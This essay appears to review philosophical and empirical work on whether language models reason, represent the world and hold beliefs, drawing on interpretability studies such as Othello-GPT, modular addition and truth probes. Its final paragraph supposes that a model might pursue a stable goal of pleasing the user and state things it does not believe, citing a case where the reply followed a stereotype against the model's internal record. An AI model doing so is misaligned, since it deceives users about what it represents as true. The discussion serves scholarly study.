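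They also consider whether a prompt could influence the model rationally by redirecting its attention. They follow Susanna Siegel's view that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. Applying this view to a model requires already knowing whether the model makes inferences.

The weakest step is the claim that beliefs have to be in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish standing beliefs, which the weights might store, from occurrent beliefs, which would be activations produced by the current prompt. A prompt can change occurrent beliefs, and the model loses them when the conversation ends, but a person unable to form lasting memories could still follow an argument. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgments as thoughts, so they need a further argument for excluding a model's occurrent beliefs.

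Another problem is that they define an associative step as one that follows a stored link, such as the one from "Paris" to "France". The words in Yang and colleagues' experiment were random, so stored links between them could not explain how Llama completed the patterns.

As they apply it, the test also cannot detect inference in a language model, because they count all training as conditioning and no prompt as a reason. A fairer experiment would change the weights by giving a reason. Researchers could train a model on many claims from an invented almanac, then train it on the single statement that the almanac was a forgery, without repeating any of the claims. Extinction requires repeated exposure to one thing without the other, so if models only associate, the claims should survive. If the model gave up the almanac's claims but kept similar claims from another source, that would be strong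 evidence against the view that models only associate. If the model gave them up only after repeated counterexamples, that would support the view.

Gottlieb and colleagues count association as a kind of thinking. When "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers, we call that thinking, and they see no reason to use a different word for models. Their conclusion also depends on models having mental states that represent the world, which they assume but do not defend.

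### Whether "reasoning" is the wrong word

Other skeptics object to the word "reasoning". Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, notes that researchers usually define reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way, and argues that nothing in a transformer or its training enforces logic. A language model takes a limited stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which makes it a kind of Markov chain. Højer argues that when its output looks logical, this is because the training text contained logical patterns. Højer prefers to call the process "inference" in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample.

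Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model approximates logic. One is how much its predictions change when the wording changes but the logic stays the same:

d = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after the change. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and renaming the people in the question changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. Then d = ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The other measure is how far the model falls short of certainty when the premises entail a conclusion. If it gives that conclusion a probability of 0.9, the shortfall is 0.1. A perfectly logical system would score 0 on both.

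The description of a model as a Markov chain is correct, but little follows from it. A conventional theorem prover that read a limited stretch of text and wrote its proofs one token at a time would fit the same description. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that training rewards it for predicting them. Applying a logical rule could be a good way to predict what comes next in a proof.

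If a model scored close to 0 on both measures for rules and subjects absent from its training text, regularities in that text would be a poor explanation for the scores. But Højer holds that even such scores would show only that the model's predictions were stable. On that view, no behavior could count as reasoning, and the disagreement is mostly about what to call the behavior. The model's internal processes are then better evidence of reasoning than its answers.

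### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how things are connected. They distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
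- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and can keep track of changes. Othello-GPT's board is their main example of this.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a list of facts with a rule that generates them.

Their clearest example of the highest level is a small transformer that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers. On this circle 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorized the sums it had seen and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it had learned to add by rotating around circles, and a penalty on large weights was removing what it had memorized.

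To add a and b, the network scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each k is the speed of one circle. The right answer has a cosine of 1 at every speed. An answer that is off by one has a cosine of 0.998 at k = 1, which is hard to tell apart from 1, but −0.94 at k = 50. The network used five speeds, and only the right answer had a high cosine at all of them.

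This is good evidence that a network can follow a general rule instead of recalling examples. Whether following the rule counts as inference depends on the theory of inference. The rule applies to every pair of numbers, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, but it works on positions around circles, which are not much like sentences.

Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, some general and some shallow. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is about 92 while others work out its last digit, and together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

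The mix of form and content matters most for logic. Research has found a circuit, a group of components that work together, for judging syllogisms by their form, but mechanisms that respond to content can outweigh it. For example, a model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about apples and edible fruits, although both are valid.

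On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, such mistakes suggest that the model does reason, because a system can have a rule even if other processes often interfere with it, though a skeptic could take them as proof that it does not. The circuit is also hard to reconcile with the view that models only associate, since associative steps do not depend on logical form. A useful test would be to switch off the mechanisms that respond to content. If the model then judged arguments on unfamiliar subjects correctly, it would have the rule. If its judgments fell to chance, the supposed logic circuit would probably be another shortcut.

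One experiment could have counted somewhat against the three-level account. Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter for many different inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the specialized weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers to factual questions from memory, but left logical reasoning largely intact. If reasoning had disappeared along with the memorized text, memorization would have been the better explanation for both.

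### What the vectors are about

A step from one vector to another can be an inference about spiders only if the vectors are about spiders. Philosophers have several theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main condition of each:

| Theory | Condition on a representation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | It carries information about what it represents | Probes can read the Othello board |
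| Causal | It affects what the system does | Editing the board changes the moves |
| Folk-psychological | Its effects resemble ordinary reasoning | GPT-4 judges what counts as a mop much as people do |
| Structural | Relations among the states mirror relations among the things | Color words have relations like those among colors |
| Teleological | A process of selection gave it its function | Training keeps weights that reduce prediction errors |

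The mop experiment used short stories in which an object's design, structure or use did not suit a mop. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to how the object was built and used than to what its maker intended. The researchers, Musker and Pavlick, were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 had an internal model of causes, because they had studied only its answers.

Evidence for the structural condition comes from Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples that matched reddish color names to numerical color codes. It could then match names for blues. If the model had learned only which words occur together, the red examples should have helped it little with blues. It also did well at a task about directions on a grid after the researchers rotated the grid, so memorized pairs of words and codes do not fully explain the results.

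The teleological condition is harder to meet. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, which evolution favored because it helped them catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights in a similar way, though it does not rely on random mutation. But training on text selects for predicting words, so the resulting states might only have the function of tracking text. Millière and Buckner mention a reply by Mollo and Millière that later training on people's preferences can select for states that track the world.

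Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them to some extent. Millière and Buckner describe a stricter test, based on the fact that a representation can be wrong:

1. Find a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly predicts a plural verb.
2. Use a probe to check whether the activation encodes the subject as plural.
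3. Change that part of the activation to singular and leave the rest alone.
4. See whether the model now predicts a singular verb.

If this works, the model made its mistake because it misrepresented the subject. If a model's mistakes were usually unrelated to what its activations supposedly represented, that would be evidence against Goldstein and Levinstein's position, even if a probe could read the activations perfectly.

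### Grounding

The test with verbs concerns only grammar. The grounding problem is how a vector can be about anything outside text when the model has learned only from text. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, conclude that a vector cannot be about anything outside text. In their view, the vectors for "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" are close together only because writers mention them together, and the model cannot detect when it has moved from fact to fiction. They report that an external fact-checker stopped false answers in their tests.

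A model may have an internal sign of its own ignorance even if an external checker works. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that some features track how confident a model is in its knowledge of a person or thing. If changing such a feature makes a model decline a question or invent an answer, the claim that transformers cannot represent what they know is false.

One philosophical objection is that representing a cat requires a causal connection to cats, which a language model lacks. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model has one, since cats cause people to write about cats and that text shapes the model. The thing represented doesn't even have to cause its representation. A barometer's reading can represent a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both.

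Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the objection with a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that when an islander invents a catapult, the octopus cannot understand what a catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view of this case, but they suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

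Shai and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in 2024, by training transformers on symbols from a process whose internal state they never saw. For example, suppose that a machine is permanently in mode A or mode B, with equal probability. It prints "1" 90% of the time in mode A and 30% of the time in mode B. After one "1", the probability of mode A is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

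After two, it is 0.9. Shai and colleagues studied more complicated processes and found that the residual stream encoded such probabilities in the geometric pattern the theory predicted.

These networks learned only from symbols, yet their activations tracked the hidden states of the machine that produced them. This also weakens Stoljar and Zhang's claim that a model's beliefs could only be about words. It does not show that a model trained on ordinary text tracks catapults in the same way, because the world is far more complicated than a machine with a few hidden states. The skeptics' case would be stronger if networks predicted such symbols equally well without encoding the hidden states.

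Millière and Buckner also discuss theories on which words can refer to things without any picture of them. On Saul Kripke's theory, a name refers through a chain of uses going back to when someone first gave it. A model that learned the name from human text might join that chain. Critics reply that each speaker must intend to use the name as earlier speakers did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Another approach derives a concept's meaning from its role among other concepts, which helps explain how "perpetual motion machine" can have meaning even though no such machine exists. But it is disputed whether the patterns a model learns by predicting text amount to the right kind of role.

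Many current models learn from images as well as text, so the objection applies less to them. It may still apply to models trained only on text.

### Holding a proposition true

A person can consider whether the shop closes at six without believing that it does. A vector could similarly encode a proposition that the model does not treat as true. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that belief may require a model to mark statements as true or false and to use the mark when generating text. The mark might be a truth direction that would separate true statements from false ones.

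The evidence for truth directions is unsettled. Burns and colleagues argued in 2023 that models internally distinguish truth from falsehood, as did Azaria and Mitchell. The philosophers Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later argued that these studies were flawed and that the evidence on whether models have beliefs was inconclusive.

One difficulty is that true statements usually differ from false ones in other ways. For example:

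| Statement | True? | Familiar pair of names? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Peru | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Peru | Yes | No |

A probe trained on statements like the top two could score perfectly by detecting familiar pairs. Testing it on the negated statements would reveal this. A probe that passed might still be detecting what most people write, so it would also need testing on popular misconceptions.

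Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the direction the probe finds. To test this, researchers could tell a model that a bridge is open, then push the activation for that statement towards "false". A model that believed the bridge was closed should plan a route around it and expect heavier traffic elsewhere. If the push changed only the model's answer to "Is the statement true?", the direction would have more to do with the word "true" than with belief.

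Meng and colleagues changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model's output then also placed the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, treats this as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that causes the behavior, so it is more than behaving as if one followed a rule, but it doesn't require the rule to be written down inside. If the edit had changed only the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in", the result would have been evidence of a memorized phrase.

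Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does, so they do not look for an internal mark of thought. AI agents that write software seem to meet this standard, since they divide a task into smaller goals, test their code and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. It is hard to say what a model believed if rewording the question reverses its answer.

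They offer two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. A direction in the model's activations that reliably tracked truth could help decide between them. A statement's position along that direction should change with the answer if each conversation produced a separate agent, but stay the same if the model was saying what the user wanted to hear. Feng and colleagues saw something similar to the second case when a model's activations correctly recorded that Greg was the nurse but its reply followed the stereotype. That fact came from the prompt, though, so the result does not show what the model would hold true on its own.
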